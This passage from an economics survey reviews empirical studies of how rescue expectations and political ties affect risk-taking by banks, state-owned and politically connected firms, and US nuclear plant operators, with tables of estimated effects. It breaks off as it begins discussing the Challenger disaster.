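Congress set up the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) in October 2008. Through its largest part, the Capital Purchase Program, the Treasury invested $204.9 billion in 707 banks and similar firms by the end of 2009. A bank sent a two-page application to its regulator, and the Treasury made the final decision. In return for its investment, the Treasury received preferred shares that paid a dividend of 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that. The program was originally meant to stabilize the financial system by giving banks more capital. But Black and Hazelwood (2012) note in *The Effect of TARP on Bank Risk-Taking* that the government then encouraged recipients to lend more even though borrowers had become riskier.

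Comparing rescued banks with all other banks would reveal little, because the Treasury turned down weak applicants and many banks never applied. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, therefore read the filings of publicly traded banks to find out which had applied and with what result. They left out 17 of the largest, which regulators had stress-tested separately. Of the other 521 firms, 416 had applied, and the Treasury approved 329 and rejected 87.

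Duchin and Sosyura compared how the approved and the rejected banks changed after the programme began. The recession hit both groups, so a gap that opened between them more likely came from the Treasury's decision. Mortgages gave the best test because lenders must report the applications they refuse as well as the loans they make. They counted an application as risky if the loan was more than 1.78 times the borrower's yearly income, the median ratio.

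| Measure | Change at approved banks, relative to rejected banks |
|---|---|
| Volume of mortgage lending | No clear change |
| Share of risky mortgage applications accepted | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest earned on loans | Up 1.2 percentage points |
| Riskier securities, such as private mortgage securities | Up 6.8 percent |
| Treasury and state or local government bonds | Down 11.2 percent |
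| Capital as a share of assets | Up 13.6 percent |
| Estimated risk of default | Up 21.4 percent |

The banks approved for government aid had more capital but were still more likely to fail. This was possible because regulators counted every mortgage at half its value when calculating how much capital a bank needed, so a bank could replace a reliable borrower with a riskier one without changing its capital ratio. The published article, Duchin and Sosyura (2014), also reports that banks looked safer by the official ratios while their risk of default rose.

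Some of the gap may reflect caution at the rejected banks, which were weaker and whose regulators knew it. The share of risky mortgages in new lending did fall at rejected banks while it rose at approved ones. Duchin and Sosyura's result held after they adjusted for each bank's capital, bad loans, earnings, size and public disciplinary orders, and when they paired each rejected bank with an approved bank in similar condition. But they could not adjust for the regulators' confidential ratings, which strongly influenced the Treasury's decision.

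Their cleverest comparison concerns 51 banks that were approved for the money but declined it. Some said they already had enough capital, and others disliked the restrictions. All of them knew the government thought them worth supporting, but they were not subject to its conditions. If government pressure were the main cause, these banks should have behaved more cautiously than the ones that took the money, but their risk-taking rose by about as much. Banks that repaid the Treasury in 2009, and so escaped its conditions early, also took more risk than rejected banks, though the increase was somewhat smaller and less certain.

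Duchin and Sosyura concluded that moral hazard probably contributed to the rise in risk. The rise was larger at bigger banks, banks with thin capital and banks in the regions the crisis hit hardest. These banks had the most to gain from another rescue. They also checked whether the approved banks had simply found bargains in a panicked market. Loan losses at approved banks grew by 6.2 percent more than at rejected ones, so the loans really were risky.

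This is the best evidence from the American rescue that banks took risks because they expected to be rescued, rather than because they wanted to please officials. The sample of 51 banks is small, so a modest difference could go unnoticed. But the volume of lending supports the same explanation. Officials wanted more credit, so a bank eager to please them would have lent more, yet the approved banks lent no more than the rejected ones. The approved banks did change who got the loans, but the official ratios concealed this, and it is hard to see how it could have won them political support.

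Black and Hazelwood studied business loans, using the risk ratings that banks give their own new loans. According to Duchin and Sosyura, Black and Hazelwood's sample was 29 banks with TARP money and 28 without. Compared with the banks that had no TARP money, the risk of new loans rose at large recipients and fell at small ones. Because the ratings were their own, the large recipients must have known that their loans were getting riskier.

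The split between small and large recipients could reflect large banks' better chance of a second rescue, or it could arise because officials and newspapers watch large banks more closely, which gives them more to gain from looking helpful. The government's encouragement alone probably doesn't explain the split, since it was meant for both groups. The comparison group is also less convincing than Duchin and Sosyura's, because a bank without TARP money may have been too weak to get it or too healthy to want it.

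Behr and Wang (2019), in *The (Un)Desired Effects of Government Bailouts*, studied the short-term loans that banks make to each other. TARP banks increased this lending by an amount equal to 77 percent of the average at banks outside the programme. The recipients whose lending changed most also took more credit risk, without becoming more profitable. Voters never see this lending, so political favour is an unlikely motive, and Behr and Wang read the result as moral hazard. Esade's *Risky business* describes research by Del Viva and colleagues, who reached a similar view with data from 1980 to 2014. They found that bailouts encouraged rescued institutions to take risks, to the point where some bank shares came to resemble lottery tickets.

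### Inside and outside a representative's district

A bank's home representative is the member of the US House whose district contains its headquarters. *Political Borders and Bank Lending in Post-Crisis America* (Chavaz and Rose, 2019) compared census tracts just inside and just outside the border of that district. Banks that had received TARP money increased their mortgage and small-business lending by 23 to 60 percent more on the inside. For example, a bank that made 100 loans on each side before the rescue, and still made 100 on the outside afterward, would now make between 123 and 160 on the inside. Expected rescue does not explain this difference in where banks lent.

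The method is the same as in the studies of housing goals, with a political border in place of an income cut-off. The effects are many times larger than the 3 or 4 percent found in those studies, although no law required banks to favour any district. Selection is much less of a problem than in the studies of approved and rejected banks, because all the lending on both sides of the border comes from banks that the Treasury had chosen.

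Recipients also accepted a larger share of applications inside the district, and the mortgages there were more likely to fall into arrears or default. This evidence comes closer than anything in Fannie Mae's records to meeting the demanding test of the political-support hypothesis, which is that a firm accepts more risk for business a politician can see.

A bank that expects a rescue has no reason to stop taking risks at a district border. Even if it believed that an ally in Congress made a rescue more likely, it would still take risks wherever the returns were best. The jump in risk-taking at the border therefore fits a wish to please the representative, or direct pressure from the representative, but not moral hazard.

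The conditions under which the jump appeared also fit this explanation. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Chavaz and Rose report that it appeared only where the representative had supported the TARP bill. It was larger where the representative had won re-election in 2008 or had received substantial campaign money from the financial industry, and where the bank mattered more to the district. The re-election result is especially useful because it suggests that banks were looking to the future. A bank that was merely grateful would have rewarded its supporters whether or not voters had kept them in office.

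Banks that took rescue money had good reason to consider the political risk that the terms would change. In February 2009, when most of them already had their money, Congress restricted bonuses and severance pay and let the government reclaim some executive pay if a bank had to correct its accounts. These rules applied to banks that had accepted the money the previous autumn on different terms.

Chavaz and Rose's result leaves unclear how much risk the favouritism added. A bank could have moved loans from one side of the border to the other without lending more overall, just as Fannie Mae could have met its goals by buying less in places that didn't count. The higher default rate suggests that loan quality suffered, but it does not show how much the whole bank's risk rose. Lending data also cannot show who started the favouritism, because the pattern would be the same whether a representative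 telephoned the bank or its chief executive acted without being asked. Chavaz and Rose say only that political considerations influenced lending, and more strongly where favours flowed in both directions.

Chavaz and Rose's finding that recipients with powerful representatives lent more in those representatives' districts also weakens one part of Duchin and Sosyura's method. In case the Treasury had picked banks that were about to take more risk anyway, Duchin and Sosyura used a source of variation that the banks had not chosen. About 19 percent of applicants had their headquarters in the district of a House member who sat on either of two subcommittees that helped to write the TARP law, and the Treasury was more likely to approve those banks. The method works only if a powerful representative affects a bank's risk through the approval and in no other way. Some of the risk that Duchin and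 Sosyura attributed to approval could therefore have been a favour to the representative. The problem is limited, because the increase of 4.9 percentage points comes from a calculation that doesn't use the representatives, and their other calculations gave similar answers.

The two studies are compatible. A bank could take more risk overall because it expected a rescue, and place some of that risk where its representative would notice.

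### Why the calendar matters

Between 2008 and 2013, euro-area banks raised their holdings of their own governments' bonds from about 2 percent of total assets to more than 5 percent. The rise was steepest in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, the countries whose governments were in the most trouble. After the debt crisis began in May 2010, domestic banks there kept buying government bonds until these made up 9 percent of their assets, while foreign-owned banks in the same countries sold them.

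This looks like moral suasion, the informal official pressure that Senator Schumer applied to Freddie Mac over Fort Drum. A government suffers publicly when it cannot find enough buyers at a bond auction, and its finance ministry knows the heads of the domestic banks. But those banks had ordinary reasons to buy. The bonds paid high interest, banks could borrow cheaply to buy them, and capital rules treated them as risk-free. They were also an attractive gamble for a bank close to failure, which would profit if the government survived and would probably fail anyway if the government defaulted.

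Earlier researchers had mostly looked for moral suasion by comparing banks under more government control, such as state-owned ones, with other banks. This approach is weak because state-owned banks may differ in other ways. For example, they may be worse run and so more inclined to gamble.

Ongena, Popov and Van Horen (2019), in *The Invisible Hand of the Government*, added evidence based on when government bonds fall due. Governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones, and a previous government set each bond's due date when it sold the bond, often many years earlier. The amount falling due varies widely from month to month. Italy had €62.7 billion of debt falling due in September 2011 and €15.7 billion in October, while Greece had €2.6 billion in February 2012 and €22.4 billion in March.

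An Italian bond bought in September is much the same investment as one bought in October, so a bank that wants a high return has little reason to prefer September. But the Italian treasury's need for buyers was about four times as great in September. If domestic banks bought more when the government's need was greater, and foreign banks in the same country didn't, the most likely reason is that the need influenced the domestic banks. In the theory section's worked example, a month of greater need raises b, the political value of each extra unit of exposure, and leaves the ordinary profit on that unit about the same.

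The extra interest that these governments paid over Germany tended to be lower in months when they sold a lot of debt, so the objection that they had to offer buyers a better price in those months does not seem to hold. A better price would also have attracted foreign banks.

### The test and its results

Ongena and colleagues used confidential monthly data from the European Central Bank (ECB) on 46 domestic and 14 foreign-owned banks in the five countries, from January 2009 to September 2012. A month counted as heavy if more debt than usual fell due in that country. The crisis began, for each country, when the yearly cost of insuring its ten-year bonds against default passed 3 percent and stayed above it. In simplified form, the equation is

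net purchases = β₁(crisis × heavy × domestic) + β₂(crisis × domestic) + β₃(heavy × domestic) + other terms

Net purchases are the bank's purchases of its host government's bonds, less its sales, as a share of what it held a month earlier. Each word in brackets equals 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms control for each bank's usual behaviour, changes in its finances, and anything that affected all banks in a country in a given month, such as bad economic news.

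The estimate of β₁, which measures moral suasion, is 7.1 percentage points, and the estimate of β₂, which measures domestic banks' general tendency to buy risky bonds heavily during the crisis, is 4.9 points. The estimate of β₃ is −2.7 points and is not clearly different from zero. Adding these estimates gives the gap between domestic and foreign banks in each situation, relative to a light month before the crisis.

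| | Light months | Heavy months |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 0 | −2.7 points |
| During the crisis | +4.9 points | +9.3 points |

During the crisis, the gap was 4.4 points wider in heavy months than in light ones. Before the crisis, domestic banks had bought 2.7 points less in heavy months. Adding the two gives the 7.1-point estimate, which is rough because the comparison includes only 14 foreign-owned banks. Its margin of error runs from about 1 to 13 points.

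The pattern appears only where moral suasion would be expected. In crisis months when a lot of their government's debt fell due, domestic banks did not buy noticeably more bonds of other governments or more private securities. Domestic banks in Germany, which had no shortage of buyers for its bonds, did not buy more German bonds when a lot of German debt fell due. The result holds after excluding the two months in which the ECB lent banks around €1 trillion, and after accounting for banks that act as official dealers in government debt. It disappears after September 2012, when the ECB set out a programme to support troubled governments' bonds and those governments no longer needed favours.

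The banks were also gambling. Ongena and colleagues estimate that, over the average 18.6 months of crisis, moral suasion increased the domestic banks' holdings by 65 percent and risk-seeking increased them by 91 percent. The 65 percent amounts to €116.6 billion on top of the €179.4 billion that these banks held at the start. The €116.6 billion figure uses the full 7.1 points. Using the 4.4-point gap inside the crisis gives a little over €70 billion. Either amount is large, and the added holdings tied the banks more closely to governments that might have to rescue them. The added holdings also helped those governments through the worst of the crisis. Ongena and colleagues point out that the banks acted as buyers of last resort, which is especially useful when other investors are panicking.

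### Which banks helped their governments

Ongena and colleagues list several reasons why a bank might agree to a government's informal request to buy its bonds. Banks and governments deal with each other for decades, so a favour today may bring one later. Officials can make open or implied threats. Bankers may feel a patriotic duty. A failed bond auction would also raise the government's borrowing costs, and in turn the banks' own. Favours and threats belong to the political-support hypothesis, but concern about the banks' own borrowing costs does not, because it would lead a bank to buy the bonds even if it expected nothing from the government.

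Differences among domestic banks help to sort these out. Sixteen of the 46 had received government support during or just after the 2008 financial crisis. In light months of the debt crisis, these banks' purchases were 5.7 points lower than those of other domestic banks. In heavy months, the two groups were about level. The rescued banks bought government bonds when the government needed them to and held back otherwise, so they were not especially keen on the bonds themselves.

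This is the European result that fits a wish to please the government rather than moral hazard. A bank gambling on another rescue should buy high-yielding bonds in every month of the crisis, and perhaps most of all when the government has no particular need and isn't asking for help. Patriotism doesn't easily explain the result either, because rescued bankers would have to be more patriotic than others. Gratitude for the rescue explains it more easily, as does the thought that the bank might need help again.

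In the crisis, small banks, banks with little capital and banks with few assets they could sell quickly also responded more to heavy months than other domestic banks did. This fits the idea that they hoped for help and couldn't be sure of getting it. It also counts against the idea that they were trying to protect their own borrowing costs, since a small bank's purchases can hardly change the price of Italian debt. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the effect comes from the disappearance of earlier shortfalls. Before the crisis, small banks bought 4.8 points less than large ones in heavy months, and banks with little capital bought 5.5 points less than well-capitalised ones. Within the crisis itself, the difference between heavy and light months was only about 2 points larger for these banks than for others.

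For banks like these, expecting a rescue and wanting to please the government become hard to separate as motives. The textbook gambler takes risks because it expects a rescue, whereas the weak European bank in Ongena and colleagues' account takes them to secure one. Both will hold too many dangerous bonds, but they respond differently to an official promise. A credible promise of rescue would make the gambler bolder, while the other bank could stop buying the bonds because it would no longer need the government's goodwill. A credible refusal would stop the gambler, and might stop the other bank too once it saw that goodwill would not bring a rescue.

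American banks had something closer to a promise of support. Banks approved for TARP learned that the government considered them worth saving, and they then took more risk of kinds that officials had little reason to notice. In Europe, help remained uncertain and governments had urgent needs, so banks had more to gain from being useful. The political-support hypothesis fits best in situations like Europe's, where a bank's privileges are in doubt and officials badly want something it can supply.

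Surprisingly, state-owned banks were no more likely than private domestic banks to increase their bond purchases in the heavy months of the crisis. Having politicians or former officials on the board also made no clear difference, but board data existed for only 18 banks. An earlier version, Ongena, Popov and van Horen (2016), sorted months by how many bonds the government issued and reported a stronger effect at state-owned banks. Because this result changed between versions, it is weak evidence either way.

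The definition of a state-owned bank is also very loose, covering any bank in which a national or local government or a public foundation held some shares. Half the domestic sample qualifies. The owner of an Italian savings bank might be a local foundation with no particular wish to help the treasury in Rome. Before the crisis, state-owned banks bought about 4 points more than private ones in heavy months. During the crisis, they were ahead by roughly that much in both heavy and light months, although the estimate for light months is uncertain. A steady lead could come from constant official pressure or from an appetite for risky bonds, and comparing heavy and light months cannot separate the two.

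## State-owned and politically connected companies

Politicians need help before elections. Election dates are public, they differ between countries and regions, and companies rarely choose them, so economists can check whether companies with ties to government behave differently as a vote approaches. Many lend more, hire more or give more to charity where a politician stands to gain. Most studies of this kind measure the favours but not the risks, so it matters in each case whether the extra activity could do serious harm or merely wasted money.

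### Lending before elections

Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, compared the ten largest banks in each of 36 countries from 1994 to 2000, counting a bank as government-owned if a government controlled at least 20 percent of it. He measured each bank's yearly loan growth as a share of its assets. In the 19 emerging markets, government-owned banks' loan growth rose by 5.5 percentage points relative to private banks' in years when voters chose the head of government. Dinç estimates the extra lending at about 11 percent of a government-owned bank's loans. He found no such effect in the 17 richer countries.

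More than half of that gap came from the private banks. In Dinç's main estimate, their loan growth fell by 3.1 points in election years, while growth at government-owned banks rose by about 2.4. Dinç found no sign that private banks caught up the following year, as they should have if they had only been waiting to see who won. The gap was less certain when he changed the sample of banks. He had only balance sheets, so he could show that lending changed with elections but not whether the extra loans were bad.

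*Fixing Market Failures or Fixing Elections?* (Cole 2009) includes data on repayment and follows 412 districts in 19 Indian states from 1992 to 1999. India nationalised its largest private banks in 1969 and more in 1980. State legislators have no formal authority over these banks, but state governments appoint members of the committees that coordinate lending to farmers and small firms. The pressure on the banks is therefore closer to persuasion than to an owner's orders. The states hold elections every five years on different timetables, so a national boom or a change in interest rates cannot explain a pattern that follows each state's own elections.

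Farm lending by the state-owned banks was about 6 percent higher in scheduled election years than in other years. In those election years, districts that the ruling party had won or lost by 15 percentage points received 5 or 6 percent less farm credit than districts where the race had been close. In other years the margin made no difference. Farm output did not measurably rise with the lending.

The table compares state-owned banks' farm loans at other points in the election cycle with those in a scheduled election year. A loan counts as late when it is at least six months overdue.

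| Years until the next scheduled election | Farm lending | Amount of late farm loans | Share of farm loans that are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | −3% | −7% | −3.5 points |
| Three | −5% | −10% | −2.7 points |
| Two | −8% | −15% | −1.9 points |
| One | −3% | −13% | −1.7 points |

Several of these estimates are imprecise, but lending and late loans were both clearly lower two years before an election. Late loans then rose considerably more than lending did, and Cole thinks a purely commercial expansion would be unlikely to produce so many late loans.

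It is less clear that the bankers had chosen worse borrowers. Most farm loans fall due after the growing season, so a loan made in an election year would seldom be six months late before that year ended. Cole's data do not show when the late loans were made. Some were probably older loans whose borrowers were holding out for forgiveness, with good reason. In 1987 the future chief minister of the state of Haryana campaigned on a promise to write off farm loans under 20,000 rupees, and he kept it after he won. Politicians may have done as much damage by encouraging farmers not to repay as by getting banks to lend.

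Each loan was small, about $220 on average in 1996, but there were about 20 million of them. Kumar, in *Risk Sharing Through Debt*, finds that the lending to farmers before state elections left less credit for manufacturers, who cut production. He suggests that it also contributed to farmers' excessive debts and so to a costly government bailout in 2008. The danger is real, but it builds slowly and is spread out, which makes it hard to trace to any one bank.

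More recent work on Brazil finds that government lending can be risky even when it isn't tied to elections. Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas (2025) studied what happened when the government's commercial banks unexpectedly expanded their lending because a few banks dominated the market. Companies that relied on the government banks took on much more debt and defaulted more often on those banks' loans. An earlier version, *Government Banks and Interventions in Credit Markets*, traced the extra defaults entirely to companies that already had heavy debts, which suggests that the banks had relaxed their lending standards. But private banks also cut their interest rates in response, and Joaquim and his co-authors find that the policy created jobs fairly cheaply. The earlier version found only small effects on the borrowing companies, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

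The Brazilian banks were carrying out a policy, and nobody has shown that their managers were trying to protect political support. Their case shows that mission lending can benefit the public while hurting the bank.

### Jobs and donations

Brazil also has a state development bank, BNDES, and the president can dismiss its chief executive. It lends at low interest, mainly to large companies in sectors the government has listed as priorities. In *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, Carvalho (2013) studied what borrowers gave in return, using employment records for manufacturers from 1995 to 2005 and concentrating on about 1,500 companies with more than 500 workers.

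Companies that could get loans from BNDES, Brazil's state development bank, added 6.6 to 10 percent more jobs in states where a governor allied with the president was about to seek re-election. The hiring came mostly between one and two years before the vote and was concentrated in states where the governor had narrowly won the previous election. Large companies outside the priority sectors did not hire more, and neither did smaller companies, for which BNDES loans matter less. BNDES lending to the same states grew by about 27 percent over four years.

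This is almost exactly Shleifer and Vishny's bargain, with cheap loans as the subsidy. But companies with factories in several states offset the extra hiring by growing less elsewhere, so the politicians mostly moved jobs between states. Running a factory in a less suitable state costs money every year but doesn't put anyone in danger.

In *The Cost of Political Connections*, Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues (2018) studied companies publicly traded in France between 1987 and 2002. Those whose chief executives had political connections, typically from an earlier career in government, created more jobs, opened more plants and closed fewer in election years. The difference was largest in cities with close contests. Schoar (2018), one of the four economists, reports in a summary of the work that the companies did not receive significantly larger local subsidies or tax breaks in return. Connected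 companies were also less profitable, and their return on assets was lower when more of their workers were in contested cities.

The favours crossed party lines, so ideology does not explain them. Schoar and her co-authors conjecture that the chief executives used company money to improve their own standing among the political elite.

The political-support hypothesis assumes that the company benefits from its mission activity. But a chief executive who hopes for a public appointment, or wants to stay on good terms with politicians, might expand that activity even when the company's privileges are safe. The expansion would not stop when a threat in the legislature passed, and if the activity were dangerous, it would harm shareholders as well as the public. This explanation is hard to prove because politicians can reward a company in ways researchers cannot observe, although a large hidden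 reward should have shown up in profits.

American companies can please a legislator without hiring anyone, by donating to charities in the legislator's district. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) collected the tax returns of charitable foundations funded by large US corporations. They also counted how many of the issues each company lobbied on were handled by each member of Congress's committees. When a member moved to a committee that mattered more to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, donations to the district fell and later recovered. The companies' campaign contributions through political action committees (PACs) followed much the same pattern.

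Comparing charitable gifts with PAC contributions gives an estimate of how much charity is political. If the number of shared issues rises by 10 percent, PAC contributions rise by about 6.4 percent and charitable gifts by 0.4 percent. If all PAC money is political and the political part of charity responds just as strongly, 6.3 percent of charity is political (0.040 divided by 0.637). That came to about $1.1 billion in 2014, or 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in a year. Equal response is a strong assumption. If a committee seat raises the value of PAC money twice as much as it raises the value of charity, the political share doubles to 12.6 percent.

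Political charity can waste money and mislead voters, but a donation to a food bank is among the safest political favours. The results therefore add charitable giving, which is legal, tax-exempt and nearly invisible, to lobbying and the other safer ways a company can seek political support.

### Owners who fear losses and friends who cover them

Studies of risk itself test whether companies with political ties have less predictable results than other companies. Boubakri, Mansi and Saffar (2013), in *Political institutions, connectedness, and corporate risk-taking*, link political connections to more risk-taking in a large sample of non-financial companies from 77 countries, covering 1988 to 2008. They also find more risk-taking in countries with sound political institutions, so the term does not necessarily mean dangerous risk here.

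Researchers in this field usually measure a company's risk by how much its profits or share price move. By that measure, a company that invests in untried products is risky even if the products harm nobody. *Political institutions and corporate risk-taking*, another international study, treats such risk-taking as good because it is associated with economic growth. A chemical plant that skips maintenance, however, can report steady profits until it explodes. If politically connected companies have more uneven profits, that is therefore some evidence that they make bolder business decisions, but only weak evidence that they take dangerous risks.

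By contrast, *Corporate strategy, political contributions and corporate risk-taking* reports that companies that make political donations have lower risk. Their share prices move less with the market and less for company-specific reasons. Donations may protect a company from hostile laws, or stable companies may have more money to donate. Share prices are also a poor measure of risk-taking at a company that investors expect the government to rescue, because that expectation steadies the price even if it leads the company to take more dangerous risks.

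Part of the disagreement may come from grouping together government ties that give managers opposite incentives. Suppose the manager of a state-owned company can choose a project with an even chance of earning $30 million or losing $20 million. Any gain would go to the treasury, but the manager might lose the job over a public loss, and the minister would have to answer for it in parliament. The manager therefore turns the project down, even though it would earn $5 million on average.

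A private company with political connections is more like the imaginary FirstRisk Bank. If it expects the government to cover part of any loss, it may accept a project that loses money on average.

State-owned companies can take less risk because the state dislikes visible losses, while politically connected companies can take more because someone else shares their losses. But state-owned companies stay cautious only as long as their owner wants them to. Before an election, a minister may want a state-owned bank to lend much more, even if this weakens its balance sheet.

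In Dinç's data on emerging markets, government-owned banks' loans grew by 2.4 percent of assets a year over the whole period, against 6.4 percent at private banks. Government-owned banks also kept 13 percent of their assets in government securities, against 9 percent at private banks. In election years, however, they kept lending while private banks pulled back. Slower loan growth and larger holdings of government securities did not necessarily make them safe. Dinç cites Caprio and Peria (2000), who found that countries with more government ownership of banks were more likely to have banking crises.

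There is also evidence that politics can protect failing private companies. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s, about a quarter of which failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. A bank failing in an election year can therefore expect extra months in business. By Keeley's reasoning about franchise value, a bank with little left to lose may use those months to gamble. Dinç also cites cross-country research by Mara Faccio and colleagues, who found that political connections influence government decisions to rescue troubled companies.

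State ownership and political connections are most dangerous in combination. Cole describes a study of Pakistan in which Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian found that state-owned banks' loans to companies controlled by politicians were much more likely than other loans to default. These companies were hard for the banks to refuse and had little reason to fear them.

These borrowers already had political support, so they were not trying to win it. Most of the extra risk at connected companies may likewise be moral hazard created by existing support, and a simple comparison of connected and unconnected companies cannot separate it from risks taken to win support.

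### Which came first

Connected companies were usually different before they were connected. In the French sample, only 11 percent of chief executives had worked in the civil service, but their companies held more than 60 percent of all publicly traded assets. Large companies tend to have steadier profits whoever runs them, so a simple comparison with the other, much smaller firms could make connections appear to reduce risk. Bias can also make connections appear to increase risk. A company planning a risky expansion may hire a former minister because it expects to need permits or a rescue, and the connection would then appear to have caused a risk the company already planned to take.

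Researchers can adjust only for recorded differences between companies, such as size, industry and past profits. Studying a change that the company did not choose is more convincing.

Cole based his main estimates on when each election was due under the five-year timetable. Ten of the 37 elections in his data came early, and a government may call an early election because the harvest was good, which would also affect lending. Bertrand, Bombardini and their co-authors tracked the same company's donations in the same district as legislators changed committees. A company's general preference for a region cannot explain why its donations rise when the local member joins a relevant committee. Carvalho used companies outside the priority sectors as a comparison. They faced the same governors and local economies, so a regional boom should have raised their hiring too.

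*Political Connections and Insider Trading* studies company directors who already had ties to Nicolas Sarkozy when he was elected president of France. His victory made those ties much more valuable, partly because the president appoints the head of the agency that oversees the financial markets. The directors were the same people before and after the election, so a change in their behaviour probably reflects their new protection. The paper covers only the directors' own share dealing, but the same design could show whether their companies took more risks.

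*Political Connections and Firm Value* uses the same method as the housing-goal tests, comparing companies tied to candidates who narrowly won elections for US state governor with companies tied to candidates who narrowly lost.

Economists have mostly used these designs to study favours and share values. Broad international comparisons do study risk-taking, but they are less able to show whether the political ties or the risk-taking came first, and their measures of risk can miss danger altogether. The main exceptions are Cole's evidence on late loans and Chavaz and Rose's on mortgage defaults inside representatives' districts. Both come from lending, where thousands of borrowers default and each default is recorded. No industry has nearly enough accidents for a close-election study of explosions or crashes, so for companies whose failures are rare and sudden, the best evidence comes from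 detailed investigations of single disasters.

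## Nuclear plants and space contractors

Economists can study nuclear safety using failures less serious than a meltdown. American reactors shut down unexpectedly, catch fire or break safety rules far more often than they melt down, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them, records these smaller failures. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors lost one kind of government protection while the rest kept it, so researchers can compare the two groups.

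Before then, the reactors belonged to electricity companies with a legal local monopoly. State officials set the companies' prices to cover their costs and allow a fair return. When some states opened power generation to competition, the companies there transferred their reactors to independent producers, or to subsidiaries without price protection. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the New York Times in 2000 that one buyer was clearly committed to nuclear power, but that one could also argue it was "only trying to make a quick buck".

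### Reactors without protected prices

Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety improved at nuclear reactors after they were sold. An earlier version, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), explains the comparison in detail. It covers 103 reactors and compares the change in safety at those that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not. Duchin and Sosyura used the same kind of comparison in their study of rescued banks.

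This comparison works only if the sold reactors would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. Hausman argues that they would have, because state politics determined which reactors were sold and the two groups had similar safety records from 1996 to 1998. But the sold reactors had been producing less electricity, mainly because of long shutdowns at a few plants, and some of those plants may have been about to improve under any owner.

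| Measure | Change after a sale | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% | −42% |
| Radiation received by all workers together | −25% | Larger fall, but imprecise |
| Average radiation per worker | −18% | Larger fall, but imprecise |

The last column adjusts for the sold reactors running more, which gave them more chances to go wrong. Its figures for shutdowns and enforcement actions are statistically significant, and its figure for fires is borderline. The middle column's figures are less certain, but they rule out an increase of more than about 6 percent in shutdowns or enforcement actions.

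Hausman attributes the improvement to the cost of shutdowns. When a price-regulated company's reactor stopped, the company bought more expensive power elsewhere and could often charge its customers for it. An owner selling at market prices lost the income from the power its reactor would have produced. A reactor cost about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with about 4 cents for a fossil-fuel plant, so each lost hour was expensive. Much of the maintenance that prevents shutdowns also makes a reactor safer, and the new owners seem to have become better at it. One of them, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to repair a generator.

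The protected companies ran their reactors less than the new owners did and had more incidents. If they had been taking risks to please officials, they should have run the reactors too hard, since politicians want steady electricity. Protection seems to have made them slack instead, which is dangerous in a different way.

The result also complicates Keeley's account of banks, in which competition encouraged risk-taking by shrinking the profits that owners stood to lose. Competition gave reactor owners more to lose from a shutdown, at least while electricity sold for well above their running costs. Hausman noted in a 2014 summary for a London School of Economics blog that some ageing plants might have trouble staying profitable. Their owners could then have less to lose and more reason to take risks, like Keeley's weaker banks.

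The sales changed both the owner and the pricing rules, and Hausman cannot separate their effects. A specialist operator with many reactors might have done better even with protected prices. The NRC's records also contain little about dangers that do not interrupt production, such as poor storage of used fuel or weak security, which owners have less commercial reason to prevent. Hausman checked whether the new owners were hiding problems. The NRC cited them less often for withholding information or punishing workers who raised safety concerns. But it cites so few companies for either offence that this is only mildly reassuring.

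### A limit on what an accident can cost

Both groups of owners kept a privilege that may matter more in a catastrophe, a legal limit on what the industry must pay the public after an accident. Congress set this limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when it wanted private companies to build reactors and insurers would cover only a small part of the damage an accident could do. Some people have proposed a similar limit for AI developers.

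Hausman describes two layers of cover. Each operator buys the most insurance that private insurers will sell, which was $375 million in 2010. If the damage exceeds that, every reactor owner in the country pays into a shared pool, up to about $112 million per reactor for each accident in 2010. With 104 reactors, the pool came to about $11.6 billion. Hausman says the federal government is responsible for anything above the two layers.

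Suppose an accident does $50 billion of damage to the surrounding area. Insurance and the pool pay about $12 billion. The government bears the remaining $38 billion, or the victims do if Congress does not pay. The reactor's owner pays its $112 million share of the pool, about 0.2 percent of the damage. Other reactor owners, who did nothing wrong, pay the same amount for each of their reactors. In the notation of the earlier worked example, s, the share of the loss that falls on others, is close to 1.

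The argument that the Act makes owners less careful rests on this moral hazard, which should lead them to do less maintenance than society would want. Insurance premiums could correct this, since insurers charge more for reactors with poor safety records, but the differences are small. When the private layer was $160 million, the average premium was about $800,000 a year, and insurers could cut it by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent. A reactor with the worst rating therefore paid about $400,000 a year more than one with the best. By a rough calculation from Hausman's figures for output and running costs, one day's shutdown costs an average reactor nearly as much.

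The opposing argument is that owners can lose much more than damages. The Act does not cover the plant itself, and the NRC can close a reactor that it considers unsafe. The pool also gives each owner a reason to worry about the others. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators realised that one company's accident could close every plant in the country, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's reactors. Like Keeley's careful banks, they were protecting a franchise, but one that they shared. An accident is also likely to reduce political support for nuclear power, so the wish to keep that support should make owners more careful.

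These arguments explain why owners try to prevent accidents better than they explain why owners would spend enough to prevent the worst ones. An owner loses its reactor whether an accident does $1 billion or $50 billion of damage outside the plant, so it has little financial reason to spend more to make a large accident smaller. No one has direct evidence on how much this matters in practice. The Act covers all the American reactors in Hausman's comparison, so there is no group without the privilege to compare them with.

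### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol made for NASA, the US space agency. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains unusually full testimony about the evening before the launch.

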